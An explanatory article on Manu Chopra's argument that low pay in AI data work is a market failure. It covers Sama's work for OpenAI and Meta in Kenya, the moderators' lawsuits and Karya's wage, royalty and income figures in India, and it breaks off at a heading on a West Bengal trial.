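# Manu Chopra's critique of low pay in AI data work, and Karya as an alternative

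## How AI data work is bought and what its workers are paid

Manu Chopra is chief executive and co-founder of Karya, an Indian nonprofit that pays poor people, mostly in rural areas, to record speech and do similar tasks for organisations building artificial intelligence. He argues that this kind of work does not have to pay badly. In 2023 he told TIME that the wages then on offer were "a failure of the market", an opinion he had held since an early visit to a data company in Mumbai.

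Chopra's criticism concerns data work, the paid human work of creating, labelling or checking the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. AI models learn to recognise a pedestrian or a threat from examples that people produce. One worker reads sentences aloud in Kannada, a south Indian language, while another draws boxes around cars in a photograph or decides whether a paragraph counts as hate speech. TIME reported that the sector was worth over $2 billion in 2022 and was projected to reach $17 billion by 2030, but that little of the money had reached workers in India, Kenya and the Philippines.

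In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, Microsoft researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for paid human work behind software, unseen by the software's users. The term is somewhat broader than data work because it also covers content moderation, such as reviewing a violent video after someone reports it. The same outsourcing firms have often done both.

An AI company can buy this labour through an outsourcing firm, usually for a set fee per hour or per item. The firm recruits the workers, sets their targets and pays them out of the fee. This arrangement, known as the data supply chain, doesn't require the client to know the wage or the workers to know the fee, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how the money is divided. Both figures became public for one job that began in 2021.

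### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) traced that job from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to a group of employees in Kenya. His sources included hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and the model was prone to violent, sexist and racist output. The dataset was too large to clean by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a second AI system to detect toxic text. This detector could learn to spot new cases if people labelled enough examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI could then use it to filter ChatGPT's output before users saw it, and to clean the training data of later models.

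The labels came from Sama, a San Francisco-based firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text snippets, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and around three dozen workers in three teams labelled the text.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade. They received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 by meeting every target. The quality analysts who checked the agents' work could earn up to $2. Workers therefore took home between 11 and 16 cents of each dollar that OpenAI paid. Kenya had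 no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

Sama disputed the figures. A spokesperson told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but did not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. The spokesperson also said that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. The gap between $12.50 and $1.32 was therefore not all profit. However, even the top of Sama's range is less than a third of the contract rate, and Sama did not say how much of the remainder was margin.

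The workers also complained about what they had to read. Three of them said that Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, some over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70 passages. One worker had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality. "That was torture," he said. All four described lasting mental scars and said that counselling sessions were rare and did not help. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said this was incorrect and that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

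OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, and that pay and mental health support were Sama's responsibility. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. This may well be true, and companies that buy data labels normally leave working conditions to the contractor.

Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months ahead of schedule, and there are two accounts of why. In February 2022 it had begun a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50. Sama said it cancelled because OpenAI added instructions covering illegal categories after the pilot had begun. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and that it had not opened the files. But four Sama employees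 told Perrigo that their managers had blamed bad publicity from an exposé of the firm's work for Facebook, where moderators watched executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior staff that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work.

Most of the three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling management that "it was a way to provide for our families". Anyone who argues for better conditions has to account for the fact that the workers hated the task but were poorer after it was cancelled.

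### Sama as an anti-poverty project

Sama began as Samasource, a nonprofit for reducing poverty, and later became a for-profit business. It still marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Its late founder told the BBC in 2018 that higher wages could disrupt local economies and do more harm than good. Many of the data workers who spoke to TIME thought this argument was convenient for firms that were getting rich from their labour.

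Sama's approach is called impact sourcing, which means outsourcing work to poor or excluded people with the stated aim of improving their lives. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) gives its history from a former believer's viewpoint. The Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million in 2013 to a programme for digital jobs in Africa, and gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. Young people were supposed to learn on the job, then leave for something better and free their seats for others. Samasource admitted in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Clients told researchers that the social benefit was "the cherry on top", which suggests that few would have paid much extra for it.

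There is decent evidence that the jobs helped the people who got them. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course. Vota reports that training combined with a referral to Sama's delivery centre raised monthly earnings by 37% relative to the comparison group, and by 60% among women. It also cut the unemployment rate by 10 percentage points. Those who received only the training showed no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years, so the higher incomes seem to have come from access to the job.

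Pay at the delivery centre was about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Agents on the OpenAI project took home less than the minimum for a receptionist, but that is a different and higher minimum. At $1.52 an hour, it comes to almost exactly $301 for 22 nine-hour shifts. A firm and its critics can therefore both quote correct figures while leaving opposite impressions.

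### The lawsuits and the end of Sama

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would end its content moderation work, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi. The lawsuit that followed was about who had employed the moderators. According to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), 184 of them sued Facebook's parent company Meta, Sama and a second contractor, Majorel. They alleged that they had lost their jobs at Sama for organising a union and had then been blacklisted at Majorel.

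Meta argued that the Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. A labour court disagreed in April 2023, and in June a judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the workers. In December another judge found that Meta's failure to pay wages as a court had ordered was not contempt. Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. By then there were 185 claimants, and DW reported that they wanted $1.6 billion in compensation. Some of them described viewing horrific content for eight hours a day for 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

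Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, an undated news digest, lists a labour court ruling in favour of 187 former moderators, which may be a stage in this case or its outcome. Either way, the wider dispute continued in late 2026. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a further suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. In November, the human rights organisation The Oversight Lab demanded compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

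Sama itself went out of business in 2026. It had kept its data labelling work for Meta, some of which involved recordings from Meta's smart glasses. Workers said they had seen nudity, sex and bank cards in the footage, sometimes of people who did not know a camera was running. Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries followed, according to the AI Incident Database, and Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. AI Directory reports that Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported on 16 April that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. By November the firm was liquidating its assets. Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) made public a letter to creditors in which Sama blamed lawsuits, though losing the Meta contract seven months earlier probably contributed.

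The liquidation makes the question of the "true employer" more important in practice, because former workers may recover little from a firm that is selling its assets. What they receive could depend largely on whether Meta has to pay. The liquidation also exposes a gap in the case for impact sourcing. The people in Atkin and Schoar's trial who moved on from Sama left one at a time, while the firm was hiring for a large client contract. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same city in the same month.

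### Filming work in India, 2026

The Kenyan pay figures all predate the layoffs, and the kind of data clients want has also been changing. Robot developers need first-person video of people using their hands, which the industry calls egocentric data, and India has become one of the main places to record it. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, a June 2026 story from the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, describes a 25-year-old woman in Chennai who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. She sends the recordings to Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States, and earns 250 rupees, just over $2, for each hour of video.

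"Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked. The question is reasonable, but the rate is less than half of Karya's promised minimum of $5 an hour. It also matters whether she is paid for each hour of work or each hour of usable video. An app sounds a warning whenever her hands leave the frame, and if she has to record a scene again, an hour of usable video will take more than an hour to make.

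She at least knows what the footage is for, and even talks of buying a robot herself. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) features Shoba Kirubakaran, a 40-year-old who packs aprons in a factory in Karur, a textile town in the same state. When three men came round handing out head cameras and smart glasses, it was the third time someone had told her to wear one. She learned from the reporters that the recordings would train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

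Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for working from about nine to six, six days a week. That is roughly 40 cents an hour, about a fifth of what the woman in Chennai gets for filming her own kitchen. Both produce the same general kind of data, in the same state and the same year, so a single "typical wage" for Indian data work would describe neither of them. Kirubakaran's $90 may not even count as a wage for data work, since it is her pay for packing aprons. NPR found that some workers sign up for recording because it pays by the hour, while many others apparently have to wear the camera. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, called the second arrangement "exploitation of labor".

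## Why Chopra calls low wages a market failure

Chopra's view of data work dates from 2017, when he was 21 and had just joined Microsoft Research. He later told TIME that on a field visit to a data company in Mumbai, he found about 30 men working on laptops in a hot, dusty room. They were annotating images for 30 rupees an hour, just under $0.40. Chopra thought their data was worth at least ten times as much, but he couldn't bring himself to tell them.

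He has since built an argument on what he saw there. Pieced together from interviews in 2023 and 2025, it has six steps:

1. Data sells for far more than the people who make it receive. In Mumbai in 2017, men earned $0.40 an hour for data that Chopra valued at $4 or more.
2. Data companies have no incentive to pay more. In March 2025 Chopra told Samarthya-Howard (2025), in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya*, that workers at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue could make as little as $0.30 an hour. He was "very cynical" about these companies: "if they can get away with it, they will."
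3. A supplier that cannot keep its profit loses the reason to hold wages down. Chopra explained Karya's nonprofit status this way to TIME in 2023: "you can't solve a market failure in the market."
4. High pay is feasible. When Perrigo's article on OpenAI's Kenyan workers came out in January 2023, Chopra replied in a series of tweets that Karya could pay 20 times the minimum wage and "still be a sustainable organization".
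5. Well-paid native speakers make better data. Chopra's own version, from 2025, is that "no one speaks their own language incorrectly". Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research, supplied the part about pay in 2023, when she told TIME that Karya's wages "percolate down to the quality of the data".
6. Data workers are builders of AI. In 2025 Chopra asked why the world's 5 million data workers did not count as builders, when nothing in the field could happen without them.

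Calling data workers builders is partly about status, but it also affects what they could reasonably ask for. A builder might expect a share in the product, rather than just the going rate paid to a supplier of raw material.

### Whether the market has failed

Economists usually use "market failure" more narrowly than Chopra does. They look for a specific cause, such as a buyer so dominant that sellers have no one else to sell to, or a product that benefits people who never pay for it. A low wage alone is not enough, because if thousands of people want a job that takes little training, competition between them will keep the wage down even when the market is working properly.

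Data work often looks like this. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) studied Sama's offices in Kenya and Uganda, where senior managers told them the firm could have around 40,000 job applicants at any given time. A company with that many applicants can pay its workers little without having unusual power over them.

Chopra's evidence is the gap between the price of the data and the wage. His tenfold figure for Mumbai is his own estimate, but it is close to the ratio in the only contract for which both numbers are public, where OpenAI paid Sama about nine times what a junior worker took home. The gap alone doesn't show whether the cause is bargaining power, which economists would call a market failure, or ordinary overheads and profit.

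The data that companies don't buy at all is a better textbook example of market failure. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that work on gender bias and on tribal languages attracts too little commercial interest, so Karya pays for it with philanthropic money and releases datasets openly. No single company has much reason to fund data that its competitors can use for free, even if many people would benefit. This market failure explains missing datasets better than it explains low wages.

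When Chopra called Karya sustainable in 2023, grants covered the salaries of all 24 of its full-time staff. He had therefore shown that a subsidised organisation could pay 20 times the minimum wage, which most of the industry had not tried, but not that an unsubsidised one could. By 2025, he said that Karya broke even on every client project, and he hoped it would need no philanthropy in a few years.

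### Whether better pay makes better data

Chopra had tested part of this before Karya became independent. In *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*, Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019) examined whether people in rural India who were new to digital devices, and literate mainly in local languages, could do paid online work accurately. Over two weeks, participants used an Android app on low-end smartphones to turn handwritten Hindi and Marathi words into digital text. They got 96.7% of the words right, and a platform that employed them performed about as well as a professional transcription firm.

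This is good evidence that poor rural workers can do the job. It is much weaker evidence about pay, since the study was designed to measure whether people could do the work, rather than whether they did it better for more money. Another finding complicates the argument. Participants were so keen on the tasks that the researchers recommended limits to prevent overuse of the app. If people want the work that badly, a less scrupulous company could find enough workers at a fraction of Karya's rate.

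Some of Chopra's colleagues were also thinking about cost. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies for Low Resource Language Communities* (Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), which Bali co-wrote, presented the 96.7% result as proof of potential. It also called collecting such data at low cost "an important priority", because the work was expensive and companies had little demand for the data. An organization can pay high wages and still keep costs low if it saves elsewhere, for example by letting people work at home on a phone instead of renting an office. Rising demand probably helped Chopra more than such savings. By 2023, TIME was describing huge demand for data in languages like Kannada.

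Bali offers the most direct support for a link between pay and quality. She told TIME that data from Karya typically had an error rate below 1%, which was almost unheard of in the data she used to build models. She is well placed to judge because she has worked on a Gates Foundation project for which Karya collected speech in five Indian languages. But she also has an unpaid seat on Karya's oversight board, so she is hardly neutral.

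Another problem with attributing Bali's figure to wages is that Karya also checks recordings and pays a 50% bonus for accurate ones. Either practice could lower the error rate by itself. To separate their effects from that of the hourly rate, someone would have to give the same task to similar workers at different rates of pay and compare the results. Her figure describes only the data she receives.

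Being a native speaker isn't enough either. In an early pilot, Chopra's team posted a message in a village WhatsApp group in the middle of the day, offering work to the first 100 people who signed up. All of them were men, and most had the same surname, because one person had seen the message and called his relatives. Karya now recruits through local nonprofits, which hand out access codes, and it aims for at least 60% women. Chopra does this partly for fairness and partly for quality, since a speech model trained on one extended family of men will probably work poorly for everyone else in the village.

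### Disruption, competition and cheap data

Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, worried that higher wages could disrupt local economies, and her worry has some merit. TIME met a Karya worker, a teacher, who earned about as much from six hours of reading aloud as she kept from a month's school pay after bus fares. If Karya offered her that rate full-time, she might well leave the school.

But Karya does not offer full-time work. It tells recruits that the job is not permanent, and it capped each person's earnings at $1,500. The project that employed the teacher had only about six hours of tasks per worker, too little to leave a school for. Janah herself had written, in a 2017 book that Muldoon and colleagues quote, that the best way to empower people was "cold, hard cash given directly to low-income women". Her objection would become more serious if Karya provided steady work to whole districts,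 as Chopra hopes it eventually will.

A harder problem, according to Muldoon and colleagues, is that competition tends to weaken a company's good intentions. They visited three Sama offices in April and May 2023 as part of Fairwork, a project that scores employers on pay and conditions. They interviewed 46 workers and managers, most of whom Sama had invited to take part, and checked their accounts against interviews with current and former employees they had found independently.

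Sama calculated a living wage every year, and for Kenya in 2022 it was 27,469 shillings ($201) a month. Its marketing presented a living wage as a minimum standard, but one worker's payslip showed basic pay of 23,805 shillings, and another worker said that newcomers started on 20,000. A senior manager replied that everyone reached the benchmark with bonuses and benefits included. Managers described yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts for one or three months. Between projects they waited "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months.

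The firm had also begun to drift away from the people it was supposed to help. Nearly every interviewee at the Ugandan office had a bachelor's degree, because graduates learned the tasks faster. This could have happened without cynicism at Sama, because clients could move their contracts across the world for a small difference in cost, and investors who had put in almost $85 million expected a return. The researchers concluded that only outside pressure, from organised workers, civil society or regulators, could hold such a company to its aims.

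Fairwork gave Sama 0 out of 10 in August 2023. By December, the firm had raised basic pay to the living wage, extended its standard contract to 12 months, stopped monitoring workers' screens and begun a campaign against sexual harassment, which several interviewees had described as common. Fairwork raised the firm's score to 5.

Chopra replies that Karya's legal structure removes the temptation. Karya is a US nonprofit that controls two Indian organisations, one nonprofit and one for-profit. The for-profit sells the data and, after paying workers, must donate any profit to the nonprofit. Chopra told TIME that he needed this arrangement because Indian law lets nonprofits earn no more than 20% of their income from the market. He also said Karya had turned down four offers of content moderation work because workers would have had to view traumatising material.

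Karya's nonprofit structure protects it well from investor pressure. Sama had shareholders to satisfy, whereas Karya's founders have no profits to gain from cutting wages. However, a ban on keeping profit does not require high wages. A nonprofit can also spend its income on its own growth, and in March 2025 Chopra expected Karya's staff to grow from 120 to 660 within a year.

The structure also doesn't stop clients from taking their contracts elsewhere. Chopra said that Karya gets no allowance on quality for being a nonprofit and that it needed bigger contracts from Google and Microsoft. The four refusals show that Karya has given up income on principle, but they don't show whether it would cut pay to keep a large client. Subhashree Dutta, a managing partner at The/Nudge Institute, an incubator that gave Karya $20,000, told TIME in 2023 that she didn't think Karya had yet been "significantly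 exposed" to the choice between operating for profit and not.

A third objection is that AI companies pay no more for Karya's data than they would pay a conventional supplier. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, studies the human labour behind AI. In an interview quoted in RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, she said that there is no AI without the people who collect and clean data. RESET adds that the industry's model requires their effort to "be available and cheap". Miceli was talking about the industry in general, but the point also applies to Karya, because it sells its data at the market rate. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that a typical dataset is "priced so low" because Karya can sell it again to someone else. Karya passes on to workers most of the price and all of the proceeds of any resale,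 but the client keeps whatever the finished AI model earns.

Chopra doesn't really dispute this. He expects AI to "create trillions of dollars of wealth for rich people", and he aims to bring some of the money spent on datasets to poor communities. He adds that these communities also benefit when the technology works in their languages. This may be enough for the workers, since $5 an hour is far better than $0.40, but it doesn't change how the larger gains are distributed.

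Chopra's critics also disagree with him about the cause of low pay. An essay from the Social Science Research Council, which cites a 2022 article that Miceli wrote with Adrienne Williams and Timnit Gebru, attributes the harms of AI to "deliberate human decisions" by companies that put profit first. A better supplier may fix low pay if it is a by-product of how suppliers are organised. But if buyers want cheap labour and choose suppliers who provide it, Karya can win their business only as long as it costs them nothing extra.

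### How the remedy has widened

In 2023 Chopra told TIME that Karya had plenty of willing workers but not enough work for them. "What we need is large-scale awareness that most data companies are unethical," he said, and that there was an ethical alternative. On this view, clients who knew how the men in Mumbai lived would choose Karya instead. The history of impact sourcing gives some reason to doubt this. One Sama employee told Muldoon and colleagues that the firm's social mission was "hit and miss" with clients. It was the deciding factor for some and put others off.

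By March 2025 Chopra was talking less about awareness and more about who would pay. He told Samarthya-Howard that the solution could not rely entirely on the market, and he named both the market and the government as payers "at scale". Wanting more money from the market is consistent with his belief that it has failed, because his complaint was always about how suppliers divide the money, and he has never suggested that companies should stop buying data. The government had already been a source of work in 2023, so his emphasis had changed more than his principles.

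Chopra wanted governments mainly as customers and partners. Muldoon and colleagues wanted governments to regulate the buyers, and pointed to Germany's Supply Chain Act, which took effect in January 2023. The act required companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and allowed fines of up to 8 million euros.

Karya has since moved some way towards common standards. Its *End of The Year 2025* (2025) describes a Code of Conduct for data work, written with the Aapti Institute. The code covers fair pay, informed consent, complaints and transparency, and Karya has begun to use it to find weaknesses in its own projects. Karya also offers the code to the rest of the industry, but only as guidance, so a company that pays $0.30 an hour can ignore it.

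The same report sets out a plan for 2030 that relies heavily on other organisations. Karya itself wants to bring $100 million in wages to workers in India, and to enable others to pay a further $1 billion through its software. Teams in Kenya and Ethiopia were already using the software in 2025, under shared rules on consent, wages and complaints. In 2023, Chopra's stated goal was to reach 100 million people by 2030. Wages are a better measure, because an organisation can reach many people while paying them little.

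The most ambitious of the new remedies is Samudaye (from the Sanskrit for "collective"), a platform that Karya was building for the Indian government with The/Nudge Institute and a research group at Krea University. Public bodies and other organisations would send paid tasks directly to low-income workers, who could see the pay and how it compared with a living wage. A large public buyer could do more for wages than any code if it refused to list tasks that paid less than a living wage. Without such a rule, the benchmark might achieve little, since Sama also had a living-wage benchmark and still paid some of its staff less.

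Karya planned to launch Samudaye in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The government already runs a platform with a very similar name, Bhashini Samudaye, as part of its programme for AI in Indian languages. In January the Press Information Bureau (2026) listed Chopra as a speaker at a workshop about it, and the government has since reported more than 10,000 contributors (NeGD, *Over 10,000 contributors onboarded on Bhashini Samudaye*). This could be the platform that Karya was helping to build, or a separate project that shares the name. NeGD describes Bhashini Samudaye as a place for individuals, startups and research organisations to develop multilingual AI together, which is a rather different purpose from finding decently paid work for the rural poor.

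## How Karya pays its workers and what they have earned

Karya sells data at the market rate, so it can pay workers more than its competitors do only by keeping less of the price. In March 2025 Chopra explained the division to Samarthya-Howard using the example of a $100 payment from Google. On average, $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs, which leaves no profit. If Microsoft then pays $100 for the same dataset, the workers receive all of it as royalties, because the first sale has already covered Karya's costs.

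After two sales, the workers have received $175 out of $200. On the OpenAI contract, Sama's workers took home 11 to 16 cents of each dollar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sama, because its figure is after tax and it had offices to run, whereas Karya's workers use their own phones at home. Grants also paid Karya's staff in 2023, so client fees did not have to.

Estimates differ on how much of its contract revenue Karya keeps. Mulago Foundation's *Karya*, a funder's profile from April 2026, gives a figure of about 30% of contract value, with a target of 20%. On an undated web page, Karya reports that 81% of its revenue from data contracts in the last fiscal year went to workers as wages, which would leave Karya 19%. The figures may cover different years or projects. Even on the lower estimate, workers receive about 70% of the first sale, several times the share at Sama.

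### When royalties are possible

Royalties depend on non-exclusive datasets, which the supplier may sell to more than one client. The prospect of resale keeps the price low. Chopra said a client that wants to keep a dataset from its competitors pays about ten times as much.

On those numbers, an exclusive sale could be better for workers. If Karya sold the $100 dataset exclusively for $1,000 and passed on the usual 75%, the workers would receive $750 at once. They would need almost seven resales of a non-exclusive dataset to earn as much. But Chopra said that hardly anyone was commissioning exclusive data in Indian languages, because companies were still buying basic data that none of them needed to own. He expected more demand for exclusivity in a few years, as clients moved on to specialised subjects.

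Workers are also unlikely to earn royalties on data that Karya's partners give away. Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects, engaged about 48,000 people before it ended in 2025. That equals more than a third of everyone registered with Karya the following January, according to its report for the year. The dataset is now free to use, so companies have little reason to pay for it.

TIME reported that by mid-2023 Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 people. They received an average of $29 each, slightly more than the average worker had earned in wages, so a resale can matter a great deal to those who benefit. But the recipients made up only about 13% of the workforce, and TIME met none of them on its visit. Karya's published results for July 2026 include no total for royalties, so it is unclear how much they have grown.

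### What grants pay for

Chopra said in 2025 that Karya broke even on every client project, but the organisation as a whole may not have. Karya paid workers a record $1.29 million in the first half of that year. With a 75/25 split between workers and Karya, Karya's share would have been about $430,000. If its staff had grown to 120, as Chopra expected, that would be about $3,600 per employee for six months, before any spending on software or recruitment. Grants were probably still paying many of the salaries.

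The Gates Foundation gave Karya $2.1 million shortly after it started, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, later gave $1 million. Together, the grants nearly equal the $3.2 million in wages Karya had paid by the end of 2025. Some of the Gates money has gone directly to workers through Karya's project on gender bias, which the foundation funds.

Chopra said that every philanthropist asks him how many dollars reach workers for each dollar donated. At the end of 2025, the figure was about one dollar, counting only the two largest grants. It would be lower if it included his other donors, of whom he named at least eight. Young organisations often spend heavily before their income catches up, so the ratio could improve a lot, but only if wages grow much faster than grants.

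### Twenty times which minimum wage?

Karya's best-known claim is that it pays 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that this meant a little over 450 rupees an hour for reading sentences aloud, the simplest task, and that harder work could pay up to 40 times the minimum. NDTV still reported the 450-rupee rate in February 2026.

Dividing 450 by 20 gives a minimum wage of about 22 rupees an hour, or 180 rupees for an eight-hour day. That is almost exactly the national floor of 178 rupees a day that the government set in 2019, so the multiple is probably based on that floor. But the floor was only advisory, and legal minimum wages in India vary by state, industry and skill. The labour rules that the government finalised in 2026 provide for a new national floor, according to Outlook Business' *Centre Clears Labour Code Rules*.

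Other benchmarks give much smaller multiples. Bloomberg Tax's *India Updates Central Sphere Minimum Wages April 1, 2026* (2026) gives the minimum wage rates for businesses under the national government's authority. These rates do not bind Karya. Outlook Business reports the pay on India's rural job-guarantee scheme, which offers households a set number of days of work each year. A 21-year-old student in the village of Chilukavadi told TIME what he earned as a farm labourer.

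| Benchmark | Rupees a day | Rupees an hour, for an eight-hour day | 450 rupees as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory national floor, 2019 | 178 | 22 | 20 |
| Rural job guarantee, average from July 2026 | 327 | 41 | 11 |
| Farm labour in Chilukavadi, 2023 | 350 | 44 | 10 |
| Lowest central rate, April 2026 | 478 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Highest central rate, April 2026 | 1,098 | 137 | 3.3 |

The farm wage is probably the fairest comparison, because one of Karya's workers could actually have earned it instead. Ten times that wage is still remarkable pay. TIME is also correct that the student could earn more in an hour with Karya than in a day in the fields, since $5 was then worth about 410 rupees.

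These hourly rates are estimates because Karya pays by the task, so someone who reads more slowly earns less per hour. The workers TIME met had each completed 1,287 tasks in about six hours. One of them, the teacher, had received 2,570 rupees, or about two rupees per task, before her accuracy bonus.

Karya has also paid lower rates per task. In a 2022 trial with Karya, described in *Bringing Work Home* (2025), Ho, Jalota and Karandikar paid up to one rupee per task, the same as Karya paid other workers for the same work. Participants at the fifth percentile for speed needed about twelve hours for 1,000 tasks, so they could have earned at most 83 rupees an hour. The economists found that the hourly pay roughly matched the wages advertised on job sites for data annotators in India. *Leveraging AI for Linguistic Inclusivity*, a page from the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, puts Karya's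 pay at 50% above market rates but gives no basis for the figure. Karya's pay is very high compared with farm work, but the evidence that it exceeds pay for other data work by a similar margin is much weaker.

### From hourly pay to total earnings

Someone who gets only a few hours of work earns little, even at a high hourly rate. By mid-2023, Karya had paid nearly $800,000 to some 30,000 people, an average of $27 each. By January 2026, it had registered 134,565 workers and paid them $3.2 million, or $24 each. Karya's latest figures, for July 2026, are $4.42 million and more than 200,000 workers, or at most $22 each. At $5 an hour, these averages represent 4 to 5.5 hours of work per person over their whole time with Karya.

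Active workers must have earned more than this, because the averages cover everyone registered on the platform, some of whom may have done little or no work. If half of those registered had never completed a task, the average for the rest would be $44. Karya does not publish the number of active workers alongside these totals, so it is impossible to calculate what a typical active worker earns.

The workers Karya profiles have earned from $333, for a mother in Kerala, to $2,762, for a woman in Andhra Pradesh who worked on Project Vaani while caring for her baby. Even the lowest of these earnings is about 15 times the average, so they are a poor guide to what a new recruit should expect. Karya attributes the success of its top 1% of earners to continuous access to work and progression to better-paid tasks, rather than to education.

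Karya's workforce seems to be growing faster than its supply of work. Between January and July 2026, it added about 65,000 workers but paid out $1.2 million, slightly less than in the first half of 2025. To reach its goal of $100 million in wages by the end of 2030, it would have to pay about $21 million a year, roughly nine times its recent pace.

Recruiting so many workers is also expensive. Mulago puts the cost at $4.20 each, against a target of $2. If Karya keeps 30% of contract value, a worker who earns $22 brings it a little over $9, and recruitment takes nearly half of that. Giving existing workers more work would avoid this cost.

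### What happened to the $1,500 cap

Karya's founders originally wanted workers to reach a milestone and then graduate to other programmes. Vivek Seshadri, who founded Karya with Chopra, described the work to Marketplace as gig work and said "we want to keep it that way". TIME reported the milestone as $1,500, roughly the average annual income in India, after which a worker would make way for somebody else.

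In 2023, Chopra acknowledged that none of the 30,000 workers had reached this limit. Reaching it would have taken 300 hours at $5 an hour, and the tuberculosis project that TIME visited offered six hours of work.

Karya no longer seems to enforce the cap strictly. Its report for 2025 includes a data validator in Assam who had earned exactly $1,500 "so far", and by July 2026 the woman in Andhra Pradesh had earned $1,262 more than the cap. Karya may have raised the cap, dropped it or made exceptions. Its recent emphasis on continuous access to work is hard to reconcile with a limit that sends its most experienced workers away.

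If Karya had given every worker $1,500, its $4.42 million would have reached fewer than 3,000 people. It has instead paid much smaller sums to many times that number. Mulago describes a new scheme that partly changes this approach. In 2026, Karya plans to give frequent work to 5,000 of its most vulnerable workers, at least 70% of them women, aiming to raise their incomes by at least 40% over the year.

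### Two estimates of the gain in income

Karya and Mulago give different estimates of how much the work adds to people's incomes. Mulago, which has given Karya $100,000, estimates an average gain of about $21 on a household income of $400, or 5%. Karya reports an average gain of 25.8% for the 2025–26 financial year, and 35% for women.

Much of the gap comes from the baselines. Mulago compares earnings with the whole household's income, whereas Karya compares them with the worker's own income, and 72% of its workers previously had no income of their own. MIT Solve's *Karya*, the organisation's entry in a social venture competition, gives an average prior income of $156 a year. A gain of 25.8% on $156 is about $40. Karya's estimate therefore uses a baseline less than half the size of Mulago's and adds nearly twice as much money to it. Together, these two differences account for the fivefold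 gap.

The extra $20 may come from more recent data, or from leaving out people who registered but earned nothing. The competition entry calls the 25.8% a rise in household income, but this is probably a mistake. Karya's website applies it to workers' income, and $156 a year would be an extremely low income for a whole family.

Neither percentage is very reliable. Karya's baseline comes from surveys in which workers reported their own incomes. A percentage increase from zero is also undefined, so Karya must have either averaged the 72% who started at zero with everyone else or left them out, and it does not say which. Mulago does not say whether its $400 is annual. If it is, these households are far poorer than those in the 2022 trial, where households reported incomes of about $142 a month. For a family in the trial, an extra $21 a year would be an increase of just over 1%.

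A gain of $21 to $40 equals about four to eight hours' pay at $5 an hour. Mulago calls the gains "modest so far" and says reaching Karya's own goal, a 25% increase in overall income, would be transformative. Karya's 25.8% appears to meet that goal, but not if the measure is household income.

### The trial in West Bengal

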